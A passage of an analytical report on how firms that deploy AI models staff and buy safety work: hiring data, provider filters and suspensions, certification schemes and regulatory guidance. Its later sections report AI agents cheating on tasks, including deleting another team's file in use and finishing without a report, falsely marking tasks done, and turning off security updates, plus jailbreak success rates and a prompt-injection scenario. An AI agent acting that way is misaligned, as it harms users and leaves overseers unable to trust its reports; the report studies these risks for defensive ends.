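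Few of these jobs involved engineering. The most common title was privacy counsel, with 59 advertisements, while 28 were for privacy engineers. When Yener and colleagues used software to group the advertisements by topic, the two engineering topics made up 5.6% of the total, and a topic on monitoring AI model risks made up another 3.9%. Only 96 advertisements mentioned the programming language Python, whereas communication, the most requested skill, was mentioned 1,030 times.

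A privacy lawyer can determine whether an assistant may lawfully store a passport number, but probably can't determine whether malicious text in a hotel description could make it reveal one. The study searched only for privacy jobs, so it can't show how many firms hire someone else to check for this. Yener and colleagues say a separate occupation could be growing elsewhere in the labour market. Job advertisements also don't show whether employers can fill these jobs, because suitable candidates may not exist or may decline.

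Wider searches suggest that such jobs are rare, though they too depend on keywords. Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of the job site Indeed, searched postings in 22 countries for terms connected with responsible AI. On average, these terms appeared in 0.9% of AI-related postings, up from almost none in 2019. Technology jobs tended to mention AI in general rather than responsible AI. Regulation alone didn't explain the differences between countries, and Hiring Lab suggests that some companies may use the language for their reputation. But the search could also miss relevant jobs, since an advertisement for an engineer to test agents might not use the words "responsible AI".

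A European count gives a much higher share. Vanta's *The AI governance confidence gap* (2026) cites a study by the consultancy Axipro that found one AI governance job for every seven jobs building AI. Companies with more than 5,000 employees posted half of the governance jobs, and fewer than three in ten of the advertisements named the EU's AI Act. Vanta sells compliance software and Axipro sells advice, so both benefit if firms believe they are short of governance staff. Axipro's ratio may be consistent with Hiring Lab's, because Axipro compares governance jobs with jobs building AI, while Hiring Lab's total covers every posting related to AI.

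The pay is good by most standards. In the advertisements that Yener and colleagues studied, the median salary was $135,425, but only some employers disclosed pay, and those were more likely to be in expensive cities. *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025) surveyed more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries about what they earned. The median was $123,000 for people who worked only on privacy, $151,800 for those only on AI governance, and $169,700 for those who did both.

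Median pay for technical AI governance jobs in the technology sector was $221,000. Benefits, payroll taxes and software could easily add a third to that, bringing the total close to the $300,000 in the earlier example. A firm with $8 million in revenue would still spend almost 1.9% of it on a less specialised person who cost $150,000 in total. Cheaper specialists would therefore help medium-sized firms more than the smallest ones.

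### Where trained specialists go

Model providers are the best-known employers of AI safety specialists, but most of their job openings are for other work. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed positions open in early March 2026. Sales and related jobs had risen within a year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

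Part of the growth in sales openings was for technical staff who help customers adopt AI. These roles rose from 5% to 11% of job openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Some of these staff may do safety work at the customer's premises. OpenAI's 21 openings for designing its own chips were 3% of its total, which implies roughly 700 openings, including about 50 in research and 120 in customer adoption.

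Denain and Hutcheson didn't count safety jobs separately, and these are presumably spread across research, engineering and policy. A single posting can also lead to ten hires or none. We therefore can't tell from their figures how many safety specialists the providers hire, but nothing in the figures suggests that providers are hiring so many safety researchers that few are left for other firms. Providers may still make hiring harder for deploying firms by recruiting engineers who install AI, because engineers who are good at installing it at a bank would also be good at testing it there.

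People who have just finished training in AI safety often struggle to find a job. According to MATS Research, organisations in the field can't take on many juniors because they have too few senior people to supervise juniors. They therefore hire people who need little supervision, and rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. Providers fill many of their product safety jobs with their existing engineers. Some large organisations had room for more people but couldn't get approval for new posts.

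These juniors would also be risky hires for deploying firms. A travel software firm has even fewer senior specialists to supervise them, and usually none, so a junior would have to decide alone which tests mattered, judge the results and tell the founder to delay the launch. The same interviewees said that AI coding tools help experienced engineers more than juniors, who often accept bad code without noticing, which makes hiring a junior without supervision even riskier.

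The 23 interviews covered AI companies, research groups, funders and government bodies, but not banks, retailers or ordinary software firms, so they describe the market that trained specialists try to enter first. Deploying firms might be glad to hire the people the interviewed organisations turn away, and perhaps neither side thinks of looking for the other.

### A shortage of people or of money

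Training more safety engineers will help if firms lack them because too few people are qualified, but if firms don't want to pay for them, new graduates will be left waiting for jobs too. The IAPP's survey offers some evidence for both explanations.

According to the report's summary, 23.5% of respondents had difficulty finding qualified AI professionals, but in its chart of obstacles to AI governance, 31% cited a shortage of them. The report doesn't explain the difference. In the same chart, 32% cited budget constraints. The most common answers, at 49% each, were that the organisation didn't understand AI or didn't understand its obligations. Such an organisation may not know which kind of specialist it needs.

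Other answers are clearer evidence of a lack of money. Asked about their AI governance budget, 64% of respondents called it insufficient and 18% sufficient. Among those who reported a shortage of qualified people, 77% called the budget insufficient, so most organisations that couldn't find specialists also lacked the money to pay them.

Few organisations were recruiting the AI governance staff they said they needed. Only 10 of 671 respondents (1.5%) expected to need no more AI governance staff over the next year, but just 8% said their organisation was recruiting an AI governance professional. The share recruiting rose from 6% at organisations with AI governance budgets under $100,000 to 38% at those with budgets above $5 million.

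These results have weaknesses. The average organisation expected to need to "task" 9.8 people with AI governance, but that could include existing staff given new duties, or even people who already had them. Organisations with big budgets also tend to be big, and big organisations are more likely to be recruiting for almost any job. Still, if a shortage of people were the main obstacle, there would probably be many more unfilled vacancies, and most of these organisations hadn't advertised one.

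Median pay for AI governance work was 23% higher than for privacy work. The difference could reflect a shortage, but people who work on AI governance may also be more senior, or more likely to live in the United States and work for technology companies. The difference would be better evidence of a shortage if it were growing among people with the same experience in the same place.

Unwillingness to pay seems to explain more of the gap in ordinary governance jobs, while a real shortage seems likely for senior technical people. Neither explanation fits the smallest firms very well, because a firm that would lose $200,000 a year by hiring a specialist has a sound financial reason not to, even if candidates are available.

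Better data could settle much of this. Researchers would need to know, for each vacancy:

- the pay offered, how long the job stayed open, and whether the firm filled it or gave up
- how many applicants could have done the job, judged by a test of the actual work and not by their previous titles
- whether candidates who declined went to a model provider, to another deploying firm or out of the field

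If well-paid jobs for safety engineers stay open for months with hardly any capable applicants, there is a shortage. If firms have plenty of capable applicants but create few jobs or offer too little, the problem is money. Following firms that suddenly have to hire a safety engineer, for instance because a large customer demands it, would also help. If they fill the job within a few weeks at ordinary pay, capable engineers were already available.

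### What the people doing the work lack

Hiring safety engineers is only a start, and the experience of Snap's engineers is an example if Utah's account is right. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on responsible AI, a term that covers fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. The studies appeared between 2019 and August 2025, and most relied on interviews.

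Early studies described individual employees who took up safety work on their own initiative, without a set process, and sometimes discovered bias by accident. Since about 2023, more companies have created dedicated jobs for this work, and more teams test their systems routinely. Some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

Training hasn't kept up, and more than 120 of the studies found that even people assigned to this work often lacked the expertise to do it well. In one study, participants tried to remove bias against women by deleting the column that recorded sex, although a model can often infer sex from other information. In another, people ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then picked results that made the model look fair. Such a test can be worse than none, because it makes the firm more confident about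 launching a product that is no safer. Generative AI has made this work harder, since it is difficult even to define a fair answer when a model can write almost anything.

Safety staff also often had to work to the product team's schedule, which some said left time for only superficial tests. In the terms of Choi and colleagues' model, these firms test before launch, but their tests catch fewer faults than they could.

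How much authority safety staff have may matter most. More than 120 studies mentioned that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Managers commonly resisted responsible AI work that would cost money or delay a launch. Staff who lack the power to change anything sometimes end up filling in forms, and some told researchers they feared this.

Deng and colleagues report that start-ups found it harder than large technology companies to support this work. Some employees of small firms knew they should check their models for bias, but the pressure to survive left little room for it. This fits both the view that competition makes firms less careful and the fixed-cost arithmetic, but it doesn't measure the effect of competition. A start-up with no rivals can also run out of money, and none of the findings in the review compares similar firms facing different levels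 of competition.

In several studies in the review, however, teams put more effort into responsible AI once customers asked for it, and explainability work in particular gained support when managers could see the demand. A firm that sells to banks may lose a contract if it can't explain how it tested its product, which gives it a competitive reason to employ safety engineers. This depends on customers knowing what to ask, and few of a travel agency's customers do. Regulation also helped staff make a strong case for safety work, because they could present it as a condition of selling the product at all.

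People who do a job usually think it deserves more staff and time, so interviews with them will tend to overstate how neglected it is. The interview studies had 27 participants on average, most of them from Western countries, and only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments. Many of the earlier studies concern firms that trained their own smaller models to sort applications or predict sales. Firms that rent a model have less to build but know less about what they are testing. Designers who worked with ready-made general-purpose models told researchers they struggled to explain the models to users because they didn't understand what the models could do.

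## How much safety a model provider can supply

A travel agency that can't afford a safety specialist may get some of a specialist's work along with the model it rents. Suppose a provider has 10,000 business customers and employs 50 safety specialists at $300,000 a year each. The team costs $15 million a year, or $1,500 per customer, and no customer has to recruit or supervise anyone.

A provider can also recognise misuse that looks like a one-off to any single company using its model. Before the American elections of November 2026, Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week on Claude.ai, its own chatbot site. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 0.002% of the conversations, or roughly five, contained requests that broke its election rules. At that rate, a travel agency's booking assistant with 50,000 conversations a month would receive about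 one such request a month, and the agency could not tell whether it came from an organised campaign or a single user acting alone.

A provider receives only part of the value of its safety work, so in Tsoy's model the provider tends to do too little of it. That work also has to suit all 10,000 customers, while much of the safety work at the point of use is specific to one customer.

### Behaviour trained into the model

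Every customer gets the model's default behaviour without doing anything. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company's safety and training staff decide together how the model should behave. When tests or monitoring turn up harmful replies, the staff can change the reward model, which scores answers during training, or the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany a conversation.

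This training protects a firm even if it never changes the model's settings. A well-trained model will usually refuse to tell an angry caller which hotel his former wife has booked, so the firm has less to worry about when it tests. But the provider can't train the model to know that this agency lets a customer's sister collect the tickets, or that a person must approve refunds above £200. The firm still has to do all five safety tasks, though it should find fewer faults.

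### Filters

A moderation service is a second model that reads a user's message or the first model's reply and scores it for kinds of harm such as violence. The customer chooses how its software responds to the score. *Safety best practices*, from OpenAI, recommends the company's own free service, and Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* lists free real-time filters that customers can switch on.

A filter is a ready-made guardrail, and it helps with monitoring by flagging messages to read first. The customer has to connect it, choose the score at which it blocks a message, and decide what the user sees when it does.

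It is hard to choose the score at which a filter should block a message. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 messages, it catches 90 harmful ones and flags 999 harmless ones. If the firm blocks everything the filter flags, it blocks about eleven harmless messages for each harmful one. The provider can't set one threshold for all firms, because a traveller who is wrongly blocked can phone the travel agency, while someone wrongly blocked from a crisis line may have no other source of help.

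Moderation services also look for harmful content, so they will pass a polite reply that promises a refund or free cancellation to someone who isn't entitled to it.

Determined users can get past filters and the model's own refusals. The AI security company Gray Swan runs contests to find such weaknesses. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in November 2026, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for one of OpenAI's models to 11.4% for one of Nvidia's. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would need about 230 attempts for a 50% chance of success against the first model and about six against the second. With a limit of 20 attempts per user, the attacker's chance would be about 6% against the first and 91% against the second.

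Those rates come from people competing to break models, so they don't show how well a filter works in an ordinary product. To find that out, a firm has to run the filter on its own conversations and have somebody check a sample of what it blocked and what it let through.

Total protection also depends on how many customers connect the filter. If half of all harmful messages pass through a filter that catches 90% of them, it catches 45% overall. The customers who leave it off are probably the ones without an engineer. Providers can easily count the customers who use their filters, because the requests arrive at their own servers. That number would be more informative than a list of features.

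### Rules, monitoring and suspension

A usage policy sets out what customers and their users may not do with a model. Providers enforce it partly with classifiers, which are models that each look for one kind of harm in the traffic. If a classifier detects a possible attempt to write spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation. OpenAI says the safeguards it applies itself include safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and misalignment monitoring.

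The provider can also cut a customer off. Anthropic warns customers that they may lose access if they break its terms, and OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says the company responds to abuse by restricting or ending access.

A suspension can affect many people who broke no rules. Suppose a fraudster misuses the booking assistant on one agency's website. If the provider can't tell the software firm's users apart, it may have to suspend the firm, and all two hundred agencies would lose their assistant. To avoid this, the firm can attach a safety identifier to each request, a scrambled code that stands for one user without revealing a name. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that OpenAI can then block that user instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them. According to its *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*, OpenAI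 can also give firms that use them more useful feedback about violations.

All this covers monitoring for misuse and part of responding to incidents, but the provider's monitoring won't reveal honest mistakes. The firm has to send the identifiers and keep its own records so it can find the conversation behind a complaint. Anthropic also advises customers to warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules. Someone at the firm has to read the provider's warnings and decide beforehand what happens to travellers if the assistant suddenly stops.

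### Documentation and testing tools

Some of the best advice in providers' guides costs very little to follow. Anthropic suggests letting users choose only from a limited set of prompts, or letting Claude consult only documents the firm already has. A travel agency could replace its open text box with buttons for customers' six most common requests, which would remove many opportunities for misuse and confusion.

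The same guides show that the provider leaves much of the safety work to the customer. Anthropic's *I'm planning to launch a product using Claude* calls safety "a shared responsibility" and describes Anthropic's own features as "not failsafe". It recommends that a qualified professional review sensitive information before consumers see it. For products that serve children, Anthropic says it may supply a child-safety system prompt, but it expects the firm to consider age checks, filtering and monitoring, because the firm is "best situated" to understand how its users behave. A guide like this helps a firm notice which tasks it has neglected, but somebody still has to read it and do them.

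AI tools can do much of the work of testing. One model writes several hundred messages as a customer, the assistant answers them, and another model grades the answers against rules a person wrote. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test that paired 300 harmful requests about elections with 300 legitimate ones, so a model couldn't do well by refusing everything. A software firm could use the same design, pairing 300 refund requests that an agency's terms allow with 300 that they forbid.

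Tools like this probably help most with retesting. Once the tests exist, the firm can run them overnight whenever the provider changes the model. But someone has to write the correct answers, which differ between an agency that sells ferry tickets and one that sells cruises. The model that marks the answers may also make the same mistakes as the model it marks. If both read 03/04 as 4 March when the customer meant 3 April, the assistant will pass the test even though it books the wrong day.

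Tests also go out of date when customers' questions change. In mid-October, about 0.5% of American conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, but on Election Day three weeks later the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). A travel agency would see a similar jump in questions about refunds if a strike closed an airport, and tests based on a quiet month might cover few of those questions.

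OpenAI's Codex Security tests a developer's code, not a model's answers. OpenAI says it looks for weaknesses, confirms that they are real and helps to fix them. It could plausibly find a flaw in a refund tool that lets any logged-in user collect the refund for anyone's booking. It would have no basis for flagging a £400 refund limit that should have been £200, because the code works as written.

It is unclear how many companies use a provider's testing tools, because VentureBeat's figures jumped too much between July and August to be reliable. But its August survey showed that features often pass a company's tests and then fail customers.

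### Engineers lent to customers

A provider's engineer who works inside a customer's business can see the model, the tools and the customer's data together. The engineer can help with all five tasks, but only during the visit. Denain and Hutcheson's count of job openings suggests that providers are hiring many people to help customers adopt AI.

Small firms are unlikely to get one of these engineers. At $300,000 a year, six weeks of an engineer's time costs about $35,000. A provider will spend that on a bank that pays it $5 million a year, but not on an agency that pays it $2,000.

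Anthropic's plans follow this pattern. It has announced that it will train and certify 30,000 employees of the consultancy PwC on Claude and set up a joint centre with the firm, while it offers small businesses a package of connectors and ready-made workflows. This makes commercial sense, but the human help goes mostly to companies that can afford their own safety staff.

The customer also needs an employee who understands what the visiting engineer built. If nobody can run the tests the engineer leaves behind, the customer cannot recheck its system when the model changes. The provider sends the engineer mainly to get the model into use, so safety work may be limited to whatever time is left.

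### Safeguards that stay in the provider's app

It is risky to assume that a product will behave like the provider's own chatbot because both use the same model, as a test of election information shows. Testers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), 14% of the answers they gave in October on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

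Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web interface.

Anthropic's explanation is consistent with its account of how the safeguards work. In April, the company said that Claude.ai's system prompt gives Claude instructions on political neutrality in every conversation, and that a banner on the site directs people who ask about voting to TurboVote, a nonpartisan guide. A product that another firm builds on Claude won't have either safeguard unless that firm adds its own version.

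Neutrality instructions and banners don't correct wrong answers, such as a mistaken registration deadline. Web search probably matters more, because it can find changes made after a model's training ended, such as a moved polling place. When Anthropic tested this, its models searched the web for 92% and 95% of prompts about the midterms. Claude was due to start drawing its answers on voting from a database of official sources in the second half of October, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026), so some of the test answers may have come too early to use it.

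If the results were comparable on the web, the safeguards in Anthropic's own app weren't preventing these errors either. Error rates for both interfaces, on the same questions in the same week, would show whether the results were comparable.

The dispute makes little difference to a town council that wants to build a voting helpline on Claude, because the app that the council tried wasn't good enough and the helpline will be no better. It will be less reliable than the app if Anthropic is right, and about as reliable if the nonprofit is right.

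The council wouldn't have learned of the risk from Anthropic's published scores. In April, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 requests in the paired election test. That test measured whether the model refused harmful requests and helped with legitimate ones, so a model could do well on it and still give the wrong address.

The difference between apps and developer interfaces has caused disputes before. In 2024 the research group AlgorithmWatch collected 107,021 chatbot answers about three German state elections and found the chatbots unreliable. According to Marsh (2024), in *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods*, Google replied that nobody could have got the same answers from its Gemini app, because the test had used the API and the app blocked election questions. That is a fair defence of the app, but it suggests that firms building on Gemini that summer didn't get the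 block. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that in another test that year, most raters judged about half the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 told them that Californians could vote by text message.

The same problem can arise outside elections. Anthropic says its own products compare uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material. A firm that accepts images from users therefore can't assume that the provider is checking them.

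### What a firm inherits with its choice of model

A firm takes on some risk just by choosing a model. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A booking agent might similarly clear a backlog of refund requests by closing them all unread.

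Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and repeated each version of a scenario five times. These are eight of the results:

| Model | Provider | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
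| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot also did badly, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A firm can't judge a model by its provider alone, since Google's three models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The ranking is probably a better guide than the exact rates, because ordinary bookings may give an agent fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios do.

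Cheating rates alone can't show whether cheaper models cheat more. That comparison also requires knowing what each of the 20 models costs per finished task. The price per token isn't enough, because a model that takes more steps uses more tokens.

A firm can still work out how much extra a more honest model is worth by multiplying the difference between the two models' cheating rates by the cost of putting one cheated task right. If that cost is £5, then at Gray Swan's cheating rates, GPT-6.2 Astra would be worth up to £3.10 more per task than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 1.5p more than GPT-6.2 Sol.

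A firm that chooses on price alone doesn't make this calculation. It sees the price on its invoice, but a task that the agent falsely reports as finished looks just like a finished one. The firm's customers may bear the £5 cost instead, for instance if they give up on a refund they were owed. The firm could then save money by picking the model that cheats more.

Telling an agent not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that instructions against cheating cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. A firm can write such an instruction in a few minutes, but to find out whether it worked, somebody has to check what the agent did rather than what it reported.

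### Why a provider may not insist

Providers usually charge by use, so a customer that spends three months testing pays very little in that time. But bad publicity about a customer's product can also hurt the provider whose model it uses. Free filters serve both interests, because they make a launch easier as well as safer. A compulsory safety step slows a launch, which may be one reason OpenAI recommends safety identifiers but doesn't require them. Contracts that shift responsibility to the customer give providers even less reason to require such steps.

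Suspending a customer also costs the provider that customer's fees. The loss hardly matters if the customer is a small toy company, but a provider would probably issue warnings and send an engineer before it cut off a bank that paid $5 million a year.

A suspended customer can also switch providers, as FoloToy did with its talking bear, and the new provider may not know why the old one cut it off. The threat of suspension works better against firms with complicated products. The survey Marshall reported found that replacing the model in a working product often takes at least a few weeks. A firm with a simple chatbot might be running again within days, but a software firm whose two hundred agencies went without their assistant for weeks might lose many of them for good, so it has a strong reason to follow the provider's rules.

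A provider could demand more of all its customers, for example by refusing to power any agent that pays out money until the company that built the agent shows test results. But it would risk losing customers to any rival that didn't require this. Providers therefore have much the same problem as the two software firms that would both rather wait, but launch because each expects the other to.

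## What standards, audits and insurance add

Model providers may be afraid to require safety tests of their customers, but buyers and insurers can ask for an outside certificate whichever model a firm rents. The case for relying on outsiders is that experts can write the rules once, and a firm without experts can then follow them. An independent auditor checks that the firm has followed them, and an insurer prices the remaining risk. The travel agency would only need to ask its software supplier for a certificate and proof of insurance.

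Certification could also slow the race to launch. If large customers buy only certified assistants and certification takes ten weeks, a software firm gains little by skipping tests to finish its product eight weeks early. In Choi and colleagues' model, this corresponds to a smaller first-mover advantage. How much safety customers gain depends on what the certificate covers.

### Certifying a company's procedures

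ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard that covers how a company runs its AI work. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes it as a framework for organisations that develop or use AI. To earn the certificate, a company has to write an AI policy, name the people responsible, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, choose controls, and keep checking its own work. An outside certifier reads the documents, interviews staff and looks for evidence that they follow the written procedures.

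Suppose the software firm's procedure requires a manager to review the assistant's refund limit every three months. The certifier can confirm that the reviews took place. But if the manager used one to raise the limit from £200 to £400 for no good reason, the firm still followed its procedure. The certifier also won't test whether a customer could talk the assistant into a refund.

The paperwork can still prevent accidents. The standard includes a control on dividing responsibilities among a company, its suppliers and its customers. A firm that applied it seriously would find out that it and the agency each expected the other to set the refund limit.

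### Testing the agent itself

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing in context. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025 as a certificate for AI agents. It has more than 50 controls, covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Schellman, an audit firm that works with AIUC, says the tests use thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells AI customer service agents, says a certified agent should have controls against failures such as invented refund policies and unauthorised account changes.

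| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | The company's procedures | A particular product |
| What outsiders examine | Documents, records and staff | The agent's behaviour, plus documents |
| Time to obtain | Roughly 4 to 9 months for a mid-sized company | 4 to 10 weeks |
| How long it lasts | Usually 3 years, with yearly audits | 1 year, with tests at least every 3 months |
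| Who approves the auditors | Accreditation bodies | AIUC |

Three months is a long gap between tests when a product's model can change overnight. If the provider replaces the model the day after a test, a booking assistant that handles 50,000 conversations a month could handle 150,000 before AIUC tests the new version. The software firm therefore still has to do its own retesting.

The seller also has a lot of control over what AIUC tests. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. A software firm could submit an assistant that answers questions and leave out the version that pays refunds. Fin and Zeltser both advise buyers to read the report behind the certification. That is good advice for a bank, but a travel agent who read the report might not notice that the refund tool was missing.

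According to Zeltser, a company can meet some of the AIUC-1 controls on safety and society with documents alone. For those controls, the buyer gets something much like a procedures audit.

### Who pays the auditor

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 rules, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Its accredited auditors collect evidence and write the reports, but the company being audited chooses which one to hire. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because accidents at certified firms would cost their insurance business money.

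That reason is stronger the more of the losses AIUC bears itself. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports AIUC's claim that "the world's most trusted insurers" back its policies. If those insurers pay most of the claims, AIUC would lose less of its own money after a run of bad certificates, though it could lose the insurers' backing.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who picks and pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. Factories there normally picked and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan arranged for some factories to have auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a common fund and occasionally had their readings rechecked. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit,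 and the factories went on to pollute less. AIUC could also assign auditors at random, though it might lose customers to a more relaxed scheme.

AIUC-1 has gained some authority from the accounting profession. In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' body, joined with AIUC to offer what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The review combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established audit of a company's general security controls, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Accountants have long experience with auditor independence, but many will need help judging a test for prompt injection.

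A second standard covers the skills of those who certify firms against ISO/IEC 42001. iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes the standard's rules on impartiality and on the AI knowledge that auditors and their technical experts need. Every certificate therefore requires some expert time from the auditor rather than the firm.

### What a certificate costs and who has one

Unofficial estimates put the cost of ISO/IEC 42001 certification at $180,000 to $320,000 for a company with 200 to 500 employees. A smaller company would pay less, but probably not in proportion to its size, because it needs the same policies and risk assessments. If a firm with $8 million in revenue got certified for $60,000, it would spend 0.75% of its revenue. The same money would hire a safety specialist for one day a week for a year, which would make many small firms safer than certification would.

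AIUC-1 takes less time, at four to ten weeks. One engineer paid $300,000 a year and working on it full-time throughout would cost between $23,000 and $58,000, before any fees for the audit and tests. The firm also has to fix the problems found in testing, which is the useful part and the hardest to do without an engineer. The auditor Sensiba says companies that already hold ISO/IEC 42001 certification have a head start because some controls overlap.

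Like a shared specialist, a certificate costs less per customer when one firm supplies many others. A software firm that spends $60,000 on a certificate and supplies two hundred agencies spends $300 per agency. But the certificate won't cover the settings each agency chooses for itself.

Few firms seem to have AIUC-1 so far. In November 2026, BlackLine, which sells accounting software, could still call itself the first agentic platform for financial operations to earn it (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Lovable, whose agent writes software, became the first certified platform of its kind in August, and was aiming at the procurement departments of large companies (Stan, 2026, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*). PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* also lists the coding assistant Cursor as certified. All three are products of software companies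 that have their own engineers and so don't need a certificate to make up for lacking them.

ISO/IEC 42001 is older and open to any organisation, but certifiers were still joining the market this autumn. Lagonsin reports that the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had approved only four certifiers by September. Accreditation bodies elsewhere also approve certifiers, so the world total is higher.

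### The security agencies' advice on agents

Written guidance costs nothing to obtain. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced joint advice on AI agents from six agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), sorts the dangers into five kinds:

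| Risk | What goes wrong | Example from the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its job requires | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Somebody set the system up insecurely | A support agent relies on old permission checks, which lets an attacker reach billing and refunds |
| Behaviour | The agent does something nobody intended | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
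| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | One agent makes up an answer and others accept it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents process a payment wrongly, and the logs don't show which one erred |

Some of the advice would suit any business. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material, never to give them broad access, to start small, and to have a person approve any high-impact action. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all before giving it to an agent. A travel agency could follow this advice in an afternoon, for example by deciding that its assistant may look up bookings but not handle passport details, and that staff will pay out all refunds.

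Most of the document is for security professionals. It recommends that firms running agents carry out threat modelling, attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and require fresh cryptographic proof of identity before each privileged action. An appendix lists what to have in place before using agents, including login credentials that expire when a job is done and an incident response team that practises regularly. The agencies wrote for government, critical infrastructure and industry, so they could expect some readers to have such teams. A firm without a security engineer would struggle even to tell which recommendations it had met.

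Organisations following the appendix must also use only components they fully understand. Read literally, this rules out renting a frontier model, since not even the provider fully understands how one works.

The agencies also warn that current evaluations capture only part of real conditions and that slight changes of wording can alter their results. They say such gaps can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. This applies to the tests behind AIUC-1 as much as to a firm's own.

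### How American banks check the models they buy

Banks have had to deal with bought models for much longer. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that told banks to validate their models, including those from outside suppliers. It also called for "effective challenge", which is critical review by people who know the subject, are independent of the model's builders, and have enough influence to get changes made. According to Utah, Snap's engineers lacked that influence.

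After the 2011 guidance, large American banks built up departments of model validators, and consultancies sold validation to banks that didn't have their own. The guidance gave banks a reason to hire experts and gave those experts some standing when they objected to a model. Banks still needed the experts, and even one that hires an outside validator needs somebody who can oversee the work and act on it.

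On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The new guidance still calls for effective challenge and for validation of suppliers' models, including those whose code and data the supplier keeps secret. But it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it states that regulators won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

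The new guidance also excludes generative AI and agents because regulators consider them novel and fast-changing. It covers a statistical formula that scores loan applications, but not a chatbot that explains the loans to customers. *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7* (Leung, 2026) reports that the regulators let banks choose their own controls for such systems and plan a separate request for information about AI model risk.

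Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, banks should generally validate a model before first using it, but an "urgent business need" may justify using it sooner, with limits or closer monitoring. A manager could easily describe a rival's launch as an urgent business need, and the exception would then apply just when the pressure to skip validation was greatest.

### Audits for six large companies

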